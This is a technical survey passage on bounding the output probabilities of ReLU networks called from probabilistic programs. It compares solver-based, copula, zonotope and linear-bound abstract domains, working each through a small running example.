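Some methods that look similar don't produce bounds. Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, propagate the probabilities of grid cells through a network and spread each cell's probability evenly over its points when mapping back from cells to points. They describe their framework as giving an average case rather than a safe one.

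### Recovering the dependence with a solver

PAF, the tool of Constantinides, Dahlqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Rigorous Roundoff Error Analysis of Probabilistic Floating-Point Computations*, starts from unknown dependence and then rules out combinations that can't occur. It analyses the rounding errors of arithmetic on random inputs, where the same problem arises in expressions such as (X + Y) ÷ Y. For every intermediate value, PAF keeps a Dempster-Shafer structure and a trace, which is the list of operations that produced the value. If two operands are dependent, it proceeds as follows:

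1. Take each pair of intervals, one from each operand, and apply the operation with interval arithmetic.
2. Ask an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, to shrink the resulting interval.
3. Ask the solver whether any inputs consistent with both traces put the operands in these two intervals. If none do, give the pair probability 0.
4. Find bounds on the remaining probabilities with the linear program.

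PAF accepts only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so it can't read the running example as it stands, but its steps are easy to follow by hand if the trace includes the network's formula. Each piece of x includes only one of its ends, so neighbouring pieces don't share an endpoint. Step 3 then rules out 12 of the 16 pairs of x and y pieces, and each of the remaining four must have mass 0.25. Without step 2, the bounds would be 0 to 0.25 for d > 0.6 and 0 to 1 for d > 0.25, the same as those from the four-piece interval analysis at the start. So step 3 recovers only which piece of x goes with which piece of y.

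Step 2 supplies the relation within each piece. The solver can shrink the range of d from [0, 0.75] to [0.25, 0.5] on the first piece and from [-0.25, 0.5] to [0, 0.25] on the second. On the other two it shrinks the range to 0. Now P(d > 0.6) is exactly 0 and P(d > 0.25) is exactly 0.25. The second value is exact because an edge between pieces happens to fall at x = -0.5.

Constantinides and colleagues compared PAF with PrAn, an earlier tool built on probabilistic affine forms, which track only linear dependence. Each tool bounded the rounding error at 99% confidence on 27 standard benchmarks. PAF's bound was tighter on 20 of them with uniform inputs and on 26 with normal inputs. It is unclear how much the solver contributed, since PAF also models rounding error differently and no experiment ran PAF without the solver.

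This method requires a lot of computation. With 50 intervals per operand, a single dependent operation can involve 2,500 pairs. PAF took 10 minutes to 11 hours per benchmark, mostly because solver queries timed out. *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (Tao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) still calls PAF the state of the art in its field, but reports that it took more than two hours on 18 cores for an expression with seven operations, and even a small network has thousands.

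PAF treats each rounding factor as independent of the value it multiplies, although the value completely determines the rounding error. Constantinides and colleagues justify this by proving that the two are almost uncorrelated and by checking the results against simulations. But zero correlation doesn't imply independence. If x is uniform on [-1, 1] and a network returns y = |x|, the correlation is 0, yet P(x > 0.9 and y > 0.9) is 0.05, while assuming independence gives 0.005. For rounding errors of about one part in ten million, the effect on the final bounds is probably tiny, but the proof doesn't establish that.

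Tao and colleagues avoid joint distributions by bounding averages. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a positive threshold with probability at most its average divided by that threshold. Applying the inequality to powers of the quantity often gives better bounds. Tao and colleagues write each input x as x⁺ - x⁻, its positive part minus its negative part, and expand the expression into products of independent terms whose averages are easy to compute. In the running example, this split turns d into 0.5·x⁻, which has an average of 0.125, so P(d > 0.6) is at most 0.21. Using the tenth power of d lowers the bound below 0.01. This works because x cancels in the formula, as it did in the earlier algebraic repair. The method handles polynomials and fractions, which do not include deep ReLU networks.

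### Coupling intervals with imprecise copulas

In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) propagate the dependence through the network. They describe each variable by an interval belief structure, which is a Dempster-Shafer structure whose masses may be ranges. They represent the dependence between variables by an imprecise copula, a lower and an upper function that enclose the unknown true copula. The result is meant to hold for every input distribution that fits this description.

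Before each step, the analysis tightens the mass ranges using the fact that the masses add up to 1. If there are only two intervals, with masses in [0.2, 0.9] and [0.3, 0.5], the first mass must lie in [0.5, 0.7].

The affine step handles a weighted sum of units. It takes every combination of one interval per unit and adds the intervals. The mass of the combination comes from the copula. For two variables, the probability that one has rank between a₁ and a₂ while the other has rank between b₁ and b₂ is

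C(a₂, b₂) - C(a₁, b₂) - C(a₂, b₁) + C(a₁, b₁)

For a lower bound on the mass, the method uses the lower copula in the terms with a plus sign and the upper copula in the terms with a minus sign. For an upper bound, it does the reverse. It also records which combination each new interval came from so that it can build the copula of the next layer's variables.

These bounds can be looser than necessary. If nothing is known about the dependence, for example, the two envelopes are W and M. For the rectangle of ranks from 0.25 to 0.5 in both variables, the upper bound is then 0.5 - 0 - 0 + 0.25 = 0.75, but each variable has at most 0.25 of its mass there. Capping each combination's upper bound at the smaller of the two masses would be sound and would remove this excess.

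If the activation function is strictly increasing, the method only has to apply it to the ends of each interval, which doesn't change the ranks. A ReLU sends all negative values to 0, so many ranks share one value and the copula is no longer well defined there. The method therefore merges all intervals that start at or below 0 into one.

Here is what the two steps do to the running example with four pieces:

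| Values of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(-x) | Mass | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [-1, -0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | 0.25 | [-0.5, 0.25] |
| [-0.5, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 | [-0.25, 0.5] |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | 0.25 | [0.25, 1] |

The fourth combination, with both units in [0.5, 1], gets mass 0, whereas assuming independence would give it 0.0625. The method therefore correctly captures the dependence that the network creates between its units. The drawback of merging is that the middle row now covers half of the probability and the intervals for y overlap.

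At the end, the algorithm returns the marginals of the network's outputs and the copula between those outputs, but not the joint distribution of input and output. The table's first column lists the values of x only for the reader, and the algorithm doesn't keep them. With a single output y, the dependence between x and y is therefore still unknown, as it was at the start of this section. If the program then subtracts x, the upper bound on P(d > 0.6) is 0.75.

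One way around this is to make x an output as well, since x = ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) and the network already computes both units. The copula between the outputs then links y to x. With four pieces, however, subtracting the two outputs gives d in [-0.5, 1.25] for the first row and [-0.75, 1] for the others, so the upper bound on P(d > 0.6) rises to 1. Putting the subtraction into the network's last layer works much better. The weights on ReLU(x) cancel, leaving d = 0.5·ReLU(-x), with mass 0.75 on [0, 0.25] and 0.25 on [0.25, 0.5]. Then P(d > 0.6) = 0 and P(d > 0.25) is at most 0.25. A deeper network would have to carry copies of the two units through every layer, and the weights would generally not cancel at the end, so the accuracy would depend on how finely the intervals divide the units' values.

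Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues report no experiments and leave the implementation to future work, so nobody has yet shown how tight or how fast the method is on a real network. They state that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of units per layer. With just two intervals per unit, each 64-unit hidden layer of the Racetrack controller would have 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. They suggest merging more intervals during the computation to keep it manageable, which would loosen the bounds further. In earlier work, Goubault and Putot attached the masses to zonotopes instead of intervals.

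## Keeping the relation with zonotopes

Ranges, marginals and p-boxes describe y without reference to x, so no x terms cancel in d = y - x. Zonotopes describe y by a formula in x plus an error term, and that formula can still be used to analyze the code that follows the network.

### Affine forms and shared symbols

A noise symbol is a variable that ranges over [-1, 1] and stands for one source of uncertainty. An affine form describes a program variable as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols. For example, a variable in [2, 6] could have the form 4 + 2e₁. In the running example, x is uniform on [-1, 1], so its affine form is e₁.

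Several variables may share a symbol, and the shared symbol records how they move together. Goubault and Putot use this pair as an illustration:

- x = 20 - 4e₁ + 2e₃ + 3e₄
- y = 10 - 2e₁ + e₂ - e₄

A form reaches its largest value when each symbol is at the end of its range that makes its term largest, so the form's range is the constant plus or minus the sum of the absolute weights. This puts x in [11, 29] and y in [6, 14]. Subtracting these intervals puts y - x in [-23, 3]. Subtracting the forms symbol by symbol gives y - x = -10 + 2e₁ + e₂ - 2e₃ - 4e₄, which lies in [-19, -1]. The forms therefore prove that y is always smaller than x, which the two ranges alone can't prove.

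The pairs (x, y) that the forms produce as the symbols vary make up a zonotope, which here is a polygon symmetric about its centre (20, 10). With more variables, the zonotope is a many-sided solid, also symmetric about its centre.

Zonotopes handle linear operations exactly. To add two variables, the verifier adds their constants and the weights of each symbol. To multiply a variable by a number, it multiplies the constant and all the weights by that number. So x - x = e₁ - e₁ = 0, and linear arithmetic avoids the dependency problem. A network layer computes a weighted sum plus a constant before applying its activation function, so zonotopes handle that part of a network exactly too.

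### Unstable ReLUs and products

A ReLU can bend, and an affine form can't. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, restate the standard rule, which they take from Gehr and colleagues. For a unit with input v:

1. Compute the range [l, u] of v from its affine form.
2. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0. If l ≥ 0, the output is v, with the same form.
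3. Otherwise the ReLU is unstable, and the output is λv + μ + μ·e_new, where λ = u/(u - l), μ = -lu/(2(u - l)) and e_new is a symbol that no other variable uses yet.

The third case is a relaxation, and its λ and μ come from the ReLU's graph. The graph lies on or below the line joining its end points, (l, 0) and (u, u), which has slope λ. Because λ is between 0 and 1, the graph also lies on or above the parallel line λv. The vertical gap between the two lines is 2μ, so the form λv + μ runs midway between them, and the new symbol, with weight μ, covers the distance to either side.

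Inside a ReLU network, the only multiplications are by fixed weights. Products of two uncertain variables arise in the surrounding program, and there Goubault and Putot give a simple rule. For a = a₀ + Σaᵢeᵢ and b = b₀ + Σbᵢeᵢ,

a·b = a₀b₀ + Σ(a₀bᵢ + b₀aᵢ)eᵢ + (Σ|aᵢ|)(Σ|bᵢ|)·e_new

The new symbol covers all the terms that multiply one symbol by another. The rule is crude because it doesn't use the fact that e₁·e₁ can't be negative. For x·x with x = e₁, it gives [-1, 1], but the true range is [0, 1]. Goubault and Putot note that better formulas exist. PAF, the rounding-error tool from the previous section, avoids some of this loss in its error terms. Constantinides and colleagues leave the weights as formulas in the inputs and use an optimiser to bound the whole expression at the end.

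### The running example

The network's two units have inputs x and -x, and both inputs range over [-1, 1]. For both units λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, so the analysis runs as follows:

- x = e₁
- relu(x) = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂
- relu(-x) = 0.25 - 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃
- y = relu(x) - 0.5·relu(-x) = 0.125 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ - 0.125e₃
- d = y - x = 0.125 - 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ - 0.125e₃

The range of y is [-1, 1.25], wider than the exact [-0.5, 1] that plain intervals gave, because of the relaxation. Its lower line λv is below zero for negative v, so the form for relu(x) allows values down to -0.5, which no ReLU returns. But the range of d is [-0.5, 0.75], narrower than the [-1.5, 2] from intervals. Most of x cancels, since x has weight 0.75 in y and subtracting x leaves a weight of only -0.25.

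If the verifier analyses the network with zonotopes but stores only the resulting range of y in the program state, it computes the range of d as [-1, 1.25] - [-1, 1] = [-2, 2.25]. Storing only the range is the conversion step in the rule of Christakis and colleagues, with intervals as the program's domain.

| How the verifier treats the call | Range of y | Range of d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True values | [-0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
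| Intervals throughout | [-0.5, 1] | [-1.5, 2] |
| Zonotope inside the network, range afterwards | [-1, 1.25] | [-2, 2.25] |
| Zonotope throughout | [-1, 1.25] | [-0.5, 0.75] |

The relational domain gave a worse answer than intervals when its result had to be converted to a range, and a better one when the program kept the affine form. A verifier can run intervals alongside it and intersect the two ranges for y, which recovers [-0.5, 1] for questions about y alone.

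All the remaining error in d comes from the two unstable units. If x lies in [0, 1], its form is 0.5 + 0.5e₁, both units are stable, y has exactly the same form as x, and d = 0. On [-1, 0] the analysis gives d = -0.5x, which is also exact. Two pieces are therefore enough to show that P(d > 0) = 0.5. With intervals, half of the probability remained undecided for this event however many pieces the verifier used.

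The weights also help in choosing test inputs. The weight of e₁ in d is negative, which suggests trying x = -1, where d reaches its true maximum of 0.5. Goubault and Putot use the weights in the same way on a program that approximates a square root, squares the result and subtracts the input. There the weight on the input symbol suggests trying x = 2, the end of the input range where the approximation is worst.

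### Why the names of the symbols matter

The smallest zonotope that contains a set of values isn't always the best choice, as in Goubault and Putot's earlier example f(x) - x, where f returns x + 1 for x ≥ 0 and x - 1 otherwise. The caller's x is e₁. Here are the two descriptions of f's input and output in full:

| | Keeps the input symbol | Tighter shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x inside f | e₁ | -0.5h₂ - 0.5h₃ |
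| y | e₁ + h₁ | -1.5h₂ - 0.5h₃ |
| Area of the zonotope | 4 | 2 |
| y minus the caller's x | h₁, in [-1, 1] | -e₁ - 1.5h₂ - 0.5h₃, in [-3, 3] |

The tighter zonotope uses two facts about the graph of f, that x - y and y - 3x both stay within [-1, 1], and gives these quantities their own symbols, h₂ and h₃. It is half the size of the other zonotope and lies wholly inside it. It also relates y to x, so if the program subtracted f's own copy of x from y, the result would be -h₂, which is in [-1, 1]. But the caller's x is still e₁, and the analysis no longer connects e₁ to h₂ and h₃.

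Goubault and Putot therefore call symbols such as e₁, which stand for inputs or for arithmetic errors, central symbols. They call symbols such as h₁, which cover the difference between execution paths, perturbation symbols. They then replace the test "does this zonotope fit inside that one?" by a stricter one. Let C hold the weights on central symbols and P those on perturbation symbols. A description X counts as covered by Y only if, for every weighted sum t of the program variables,

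‖(C_X - C_Y)t‖₁ ≤ ‖P_Y t‖₁ - ‖P_X t‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. In words, Y may give an input symbol a different weight from X only if its perturbation part is large enough to pay for the change. Take the sum x + y. The input symbol has weight 2 in one description and 0 in the other, so the left side is 2. The right side is 1 - 3 = -2, so the looser description does not cover the tighter one, although it contains it as a shape. Goubault and Putot prove that if Y covers X in this sense, any expression evaluated later from Y has a range at least as wide as the one from X. Containment of shapes doesn't guarantee that, as f(x) - x shows.

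An existing network analyser usually receives a box of inputs and creates its own symbols for them. If the program's x has the form 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, the analyser receives only the range [-1, 1] and introduces a new symbol e′ for x. For the network in the running example, it returns y = 0.125 + 0.75e′ plus the two relaxation terms. Since e′ equals x, the verifier can replace e′ with 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and regain the relation to both draws. Without that substitution, y shares no symbols with the rest of the program, and the bound on d is again [-2, 2.25].

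Goubault and Putot suggest storing such a result as a summary of the function and reusing it at each call. For the network in the running example, the summary is y = 0.125 + 0.75x, give or take 0.375, and it holds for any x in [-1, 1].

Calls with different inputs need separate relaxation symbols in their summaries because their errors differ. If two calls have the same input, they return the same number and should share all their relaxation symbols. Otherwise, the computed range of f(x) - f(x) would be [-0.75, 0.75] instead of 0. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) give examples of both wrongly sharing symbols and failing to share them in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*.

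In the first example, two copies of the same small network receive the same input. Analyzing them separately gives the error of the same unstable ReLU two different symbols, so the output difference gets the range [-1, 1], although it is always 0. (The rule above would give [-0.5, 0.5], but the example uses a looser relaxation.) In the second example, the two inputs both lie in [0, 1] and may differ by up to 0.1. If the analysis represents both as 0.5 + 0.5e₁, their difference is 0, and it misses pairs such as 0 and 0.1. This makes the result unsound, whereas the extra symbols in the first example only made the bounds loose.

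Athavale and colleagues solve the second problem by splitting the symbol. They write the inputs as 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ and 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃, so each input covers [0, 1] and the difference covers exactly [-0.1, 0.1]. A similar case is a program that draws x, feeds the network a noisy reading x + 0.1n and later uses x itself. The reading's form is e₁ + 0.1e₂, where e₁ is the symbol for x and e₂ is a new symbol for the noise.

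For the first problem they use an existing technique, the differential zonotope, which uses a third zonotope to track the difference between two networks of the same structure. At each layer, the new difference is the old difference times the first network's weights, plus the difference in weights times the second network's values. If the two networks are identical, the difference starts at 0 and stays 0.

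The technique also applies to the running example, because x = relu(x) - relu(-x), which is the output of a network with the same structure as f. The two networks have identical hidden layers, so the difference there is 0, and their output weights differ only on the second unit, by 0.5. The technique therefore gives d = 0.5·relu(-x) = 0.125 - 0.25e₁ + 0.125e₃, which lies in [-0.25, 0.5], and the upper end is exact. In effect, it automates the algebraic repair from the audit. With a trained network of several layers, the weights of f would differ in every layer from those of a network that copies x, so the gain would probably be smaller.

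### Probabilities on the symbols

So far the symbols have been nothing but ranges. The symbol e₁ also has a known distribution, since x is a uniform draw. The relaxation symbols e₂ and e₃ have none that the verifier knows. Their weights in d add up to 0.375 in absolute value, so, whatever they do, d is within 0.375 of 0.125 - 0.25x:

-0.25 - 0.25x ≤ d ≤ 0.5 - 0.25x

For d to exceed 0.6, the upper line must exceed 0.6, which requires x < -0.4. That has probability 0.3, so P(d > 0.6) is at most 0.3.

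The general rule is as simple. Write a variable as A + R, where A holds the constant and all input symbols, and R holds all relaxation symbols. Let r be the sum of the absolute weights in R. Then

P(A > t + r) ≤ P(A + R > t) ≤ P(A > t - r)

A is a weighted sum of independent draws from known distributions, so its distribution is much easier to bound than that of the network's output. If the verifier has only a p-box for A, it can use the p-box's lower and upper curves in the same two places.

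A probabilistic affine form is an affine form whose symbols have probability distributions. PrAn, the tool that Constantinides and colleagues compared with PAF, uses this representation. These forms are sound only if the analysis makes no false assumption about how the symbols depend on each other. Separate draws are independent, but relaxation symbols depend on the draws that caused them. In the running example, setting the form for relu(x) equal to its true value and solving for the symbol gives e₂ = 2|x| - 1, and the same calculation gives e₃ = 2|x| - 1. So x determines e₂ completely, even though e₂ looks like a fresh draw because it is uniform on [-1, 1] and has zero correlation with e₁.

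A verifier that treated all three symbols as independent uniform draws would compute P(d < 0) = 7/24 ≈ 0.29. Constantinides and colleagues call a probabilistic guarantee sound only if the guarantee itself is certain, which rules out estimates from even a billion simulated runs. By that standard, 0.29 is not a sound lower bound on P(d < 0), because d is never negative and the true probability is 0. Taking the worst case over e₂ and e₃ gives bounds of 0 and 1, because the upper line is never negative and the lower line is negative whenever x > -1, which holds in almost every run.

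The differential zonotope gives a narrower range for P(d < 0), 0 to 0.5, because its lower line, -0.25x, is negative only when x > 0. Both ranges are sound and contain the true value of 0.

The equality of e₂ and e₃ also explains why the differential zonotope did better. Replacing e₃ with e₂ reduces 0.25e₂ - 0.125e₃ to 0.125e₂, which gives d the same range as the differential zonotope, [-0.25, 0.5]. The standard rule relaxes each unit separately, so it can't detect the equality.

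| Event | True probability | Exact marginals, any dependence | Zonotope | Differential zonotope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d > 0.6 | 0 | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 |
| d > 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.875 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

For d > 0.25 the plain zonotope does worse than the marginals. Its upper line stays above 0.25 for every x below 1 and its lower line never rises above 0, so it leaves the whole input range undecided.

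A noise symbol must be bounded, but many distributions are unbounded. Constantinides and colleagues discuss a program that corrects a GPS latitude using a random radius that can be arbitrarily large. If the radius is cut off only at the largest double-precision number, worst-case analysis bounds the rounding error by 4.3 × 10²⁸⁶ degrees. PAF bounds it by 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ degrees for runs within ranges that hold at least 99.9999% of the probability. A verifier that uses zonotopes can cut off the tails of a draw in the same way, provided it adds their probability to the undecided mass. Cutting a normal draw at five standard deviations adds less than one in a million.

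### Zonotopes with probability masses

A Dempster-Shafer structure can also place its masses on zonotopes instead of intervals. The verifier cuts the input into pieces as before, but runs a zonotope analysis on each one. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues list Dempster-Shafer structures among the recent methods that give guaranteed probability bounds for networks.

Three equal pieces of x show the effect, because the middle one contains the bend at 0:

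| Values of x | Mass | d from intervals | d from zonotopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [-1, -1/3] | 1/3 | [-1/6, 5/6] | [1/6, 1/2] |
| [-1/3, 1/3] | 1/3 | [-1/2, 2/3] | [-1/6, 1/4] |
| [1/3, 1] | 1/3 | [-2/3, 2/3] | 0 |

With intervals, all three pieces might exceed 0.6, so the upper bound on P(d > 0.6) is 1, while with zonotopes it is 0. For d > 0.25, zonotopes leave only the first piece undecided, and the bounds on the probability are 0 and 1/3.

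Those bounds use only the range of d on each piece. The affine form contains more information, since on the first piece it gives d = -0.5x exactly. So d exceeds 0.25 when x < -0.5, and because x is uniform, the probability of this is exactly 0.25. It is therefore better to keep the affine form and the distribution of the input symbol within each piece, and to reduce them to a probability mass on a range only at the end.

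### The number of symbols

Every unstable ReLU adds a symbol, and every later variable may have a weight on it. Debbas and colleagues analyse networks from ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, with 5 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. By the last layer, each variable can have 305 symbols. Computing the inputs to the last hidden layer takes up to 50 × 50 × 256 = 640,000 multiplications, against about 5,000 for intervals. The plain zonotope analysis still took only about 0.002 seconds on average. But the work grows roughly with the cube of the layer width, so a network of the same depth and twice the width needs about eight times as much. A program that called an ACAS Xu network at each of 50 steps could accumulate 15,000 symbols.

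Symbol reduction limits this growth. The verifier picks some symbols in a variable's form and replaces them by one new symbol whose weight is the sum of their absolute weights. The result is sound, because the replaced terms can never add up to more than that. What it costs depends on which symbols go:

- Merging e₂ and e₃ in the running example gives y = 0.125 + 0.75e₁ + 0.375e₄. The range of d is still [-0.5, 0.75], because no other variable that the program uses later contains e₂ or e₃.
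- Merging all three gives y = 0.125 + 1.125e₄. This is the range [-1, 1.25] under another name, and d is back to [-2, 2.25].

For a network with one output, then, the verifier can merge all the relaxation symbols at the network boundary without losing precision, as long as it keeps the input symbols. With several outputs, merging loses the relation between outputs that comes from shared relaxation errors. That can matter when the program compares outputs to choose an action, as the Racetrack controller does with its nine outputs.

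Merging the symbols with the smallest weights can lose a lot of precision when there are many of them, even if each one matters little. Suppose a program draws 100 values, each uniform on [-1, 1], and a network returns their average y, so every input symbol has weight 0.01 in y. If the program then subtracts the average of the values from y, the true result is 0, and the full forms give exactly 0. After the merger, y is a single new symbol with weight 1, and the computed range for the difference is [-2, 2].

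The merger also discards the probability distribution. An average of 100 such draws lies outside [-0.5, 0.5] in fewer than one run in 100,000, but the new symbol could be anywhere in [-1, 1], so the bounds on that probability become 0 and 1. Input symbols can also disappear when the program merges two branches. Goubault and Putot define a fast join operator that may remove some of them.

### How zonotopes perform on trained networks

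Debbas and colleagues tested zonotopes on a problem close to bounding d = y - x. They bounded the difference between the outputs of a network and its quantized version on the same inputs. Quantization stores a network's weights and intermediate values with fewer bits, which changes its outputs slightly. They used ten ACAS Xu networks, three levels of precision and five sizes of input region around one point, for a total of 150 cases. The table gives the average width of the certified range for the difference, so smaller is better. Constrained zonotopes add linear constraints on the symbols. The last column is for an existing tool's method, which uses symbolic linear bounds.

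| Input radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | Symbolic linear bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.012 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.074 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 0.102 | 1108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The plain zonotope was nearly 300 times faster than the symbolic method, and it was also tighter on the two smallest regions. On larger regions it became much looser. From the top of the table to the bottom, the radius grows by a factor of less than 9, while the width grows by a factor of about 480.

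Most of the zonotope width seems to come from the relaxations. Using more bits makes the actual difference between the networks smaller, but at radius 0.074 the zonotope widths changed by less than 0.3% across the three levels of precision. The symbolic method's bounds did improve with more bits.

Their main method gives the two networks separate input symbols, even though both read the same input. They also tested a variant in which the networks share these symbols, so that the input's contribution can cancel in the subtraction. The average width was 361.18 with shared symbols and 361.11 without.

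This unfavorable comparison is not a clean test of the whole approach, because the shared variant had to relax the rounding of the input, which the main method avoids, and the largest radius alone accounts for about 60% of the average. The result does fit the pattern in the table. When hundreds of unstable units each add their own error, cancelling a handful of input symbols changes little. In the running example, the subtraction cancelled most of the weight on x, but there were only two relaxation symbols. Sharing the input symbols is therefore likely to help most on regions small enough to leave few units unstable.

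One response to the remaining errors is to track the difference itself. Athavale and colleagues report that their tool, TwoSafe, verifies networks with layers of 500 ReLUs, networks with six layers of 50 ReLUs, and networks with inputs of up to 561 dimensions, whereas the earlier verifier for the same property reached 15 ReLUs. That property compares two runs of one network on nearby inputs, but a program that compares a network's output with its input would still need the network that copies x.

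## Keeping the relation with linear bounds: symbolic intervals and DeepPoly

A zonotope relaxes every unstable ReLU in the same way, with a band between two parallel lines, and adds a noise symbol each time. With linear bounds, the verifier encloses each variable between a lower and an upper linear function, and can choose a different slope for the lower one at each unstable ReLU. In the running example, the plain zonotope gives d the range [-0.5, 0.75]. Linear bounds give [-0.25, 0.5] if the slopes are chosen well, but [-1, 1] if they are chosen poorly.

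### Symbolic intervals

A symbolic interval is an interval whose ends are linear functions of the inputs instead of numbers. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, built a verifier called ReluVal on this idea. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] and a network adds 2x and -x. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] - [0, 1] = [-1, 2]. ReluVal keeps the terms as [2x, 2x] and [-x, -x], adds them to get [x, x], and substitutes the bounds on x only at the end, which gives the exact range [0, 1].

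Their larger example is a steering network for a drone. Its inputs are an intruder's distance a in [4, 6] and angle of approach b in [1, 5]. Two hidden units compute 2a + 3b and a + b, and the output is the first minus the second. Plain intervals put the output in [0, 22], which is too wide to prove that the steering angle stays below 20. Reaching 22 would require a = 6 in the first unit and a = 4 in the second. Subtracting the formulas gives a + 2b, which lies in [6, 16].

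The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) writes the bounds for a layer as two matrices, one for the lower functions and one for the upper. Each matrix has a row per unit, a column per network input and one more column for the constant. In a probabilistic program, the input columns can stand for the random draws instead. To bound a weighted sum from below, the verifier uses the lower functions of units with positive weights and the upper functions of units with negative weights. It does the reverse to bound the sum from above.

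The functions also give probability bounds directly. If L(x) ≤ d ≤ U(x) for every x, then

P(L(x) > t) ≤ P(d > t) ≤ P(U(x) > t)

and both outer probabilities concern only a linear function of the draws.

### What happens at an unstable unit

A stable ReLU either passes both functions on unchanged or returns 0. No single linear function matches an unstable ReLU, and the methods handle it differently.

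ReluVal, as Wang and colleagues outline it, replaces both ends by numbers and drops the dependence on the inputs. In the running example, relu(x) and relu(-x) both become [0, 1], so y becomes [-0.5, 1]. The program then subtracts x, whose symbolic interval is still [x, x], and gets

-0.5 - x ≤ d ≤ 1 - x

The range is [-1.5, 2], the same as from plain intervals.

*Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents the method behind DeepSymbol, one of the two network analysers in the Racetrack study. It uses a different rule, which replaces the output of an unstable ReLU with a fresh symbolic variable that ranges from 0 to the unit's largest value. The output of the running example's network is then s₁ - 0.5s₂, with s₁ and s₂ in [0, 1]. A fresh variable can cancel with itself, so 2·relu(x) - relu(x) simplifies to s₁, which ReluVal's rule can't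 do. But s₁ has no link to x, so with intervals as the underlying domain, d = s₁ - 0.5s₂ - x still gets the range [-1.5, 2].

The formula is still more useful than the range. The line 1 - x exceeds 0.6 only for x < 0.4, so P(d > 0.6) is at most 0.7. For the threshold 0.25, the two lines give bounds of 0.125 and 0.875. These equal the Makarov bounds computed from the marginals. Both calculations use the distribution of x but no information about how y varies with x, and here the extreme values of y are enough to get the best bounds possible without that information.

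To keep a link to x, the verifier can enclose the unstable unit between the two parallel lines from the zonotope analysis, 0.5v and 0.5v + 0.5 for inputs in [-1, 1]. This puts d between -0.25x - 0.25 and -0.25x + 0.5, as in the zonotope analysis, so the range and the probability bounds are also the same.

| Rule for an unstable ReLU | Range of d | P(d > 0.6) | P(d > 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
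| Numbers, or a fresh variable | [-1.5, 2] | 0 to 0.7 | 0.125 to 0.875 |
| Parallel lines | [-0.5, 0.75] | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 1 |
| True values | [0, 0.5] | 0 | 0.25 |

A narrower range for d doesn't guarantee tighter probability bounds. For P(d > 0.25), the rule with the much wider range gives the tighter bound because its upper line falls steeply enough to rule out every x above 0.75. The flatter line, -0.25x + 0.5, stays above 0.25 almost everywhere.

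Replacing unstable units with numbers does little harm when few units are unstable. Yang and colleagues designed their method for small regions around one input, where many units stay on or stay off throughout. Wang and colleagues' method repeatedly halves the input region, so that more units are stable within each piece. They report that symbolic intervals cut the overestimation of output ranges by about 86% compared with plain intervals, and that their verifier, ReluVal, was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, a solver-based verifier. Both figures concern properties of a network's output alone. In a probabilistic program, a random draw often covers a wide range, so many units can be unstable at once.

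### One lower and one upper constraint per variable

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, developed DeepPoly, which bounds each variable in terms of earlier variables rather than directly in terms of the inputs. Every variable has one lower constraint, one upper constraint and a numerical range. Here are the constraints for the running example, where v₁ and v₂ are the inputs of the two units and r₁ and r₂ their outputs:

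- v₁ = x and v₂ = -x
- αv₁ ≤ r₁ ≤ 0.5v₁ + 0.5
- βv₂ ≤ r₂ ≤ 0.5v₂ + 0.5
- y = r₁ - 0.5r₂

The upper constraint on a ReLU is the line joining the end points of its graph, as in the zonotope. The lower constraint is a line through the origin, and Singh and colleagues prove that any slope between 0 and 1 is sound. Such a line is at most 0 when the input v is negative and at most v when v is positive, so it never exceeds the ReLU's output.

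DeepPoly gives the lower line a slope of either 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. For a unit with input range [l, u], the area is 0.5·u·(u - l) with slope 0 and 0.5·(-l)·(u - l) with slope 1. DeepPoly therefore uses slope 0 if -l ≥ u and slope 1 otherwise. On [-1, 1], both areas are 1, the same as the parallel band's. On any range that crosses zero but isn't symmetric about it, DeepPoly's triangle is smaller than the band.

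Using both lower lines would bound a single unit more tightly, but Singh and colleagues allow only one because the number of constraints would multiply. If a variable is a sum of 20 unstable units with positive weights, two lower lines per unit give 2²⁰ lower constraints, about a million, and the next layer multiplies that number again.

With slope 1, the constraint allows r₁ to be negative, although a ReLU's output never is. DeepPoly then stores -1 instead of 0 as the lower end of r₁'s range, so that the stored ranges always cover everything the constraints allow. The implementation also accounts for floating-point rounding. Singh and colleagues note that two earlier verifiers did not, so those verifiers' bounds could be slightly wrong even though the mathematics was right.

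### Back-substitution through the program

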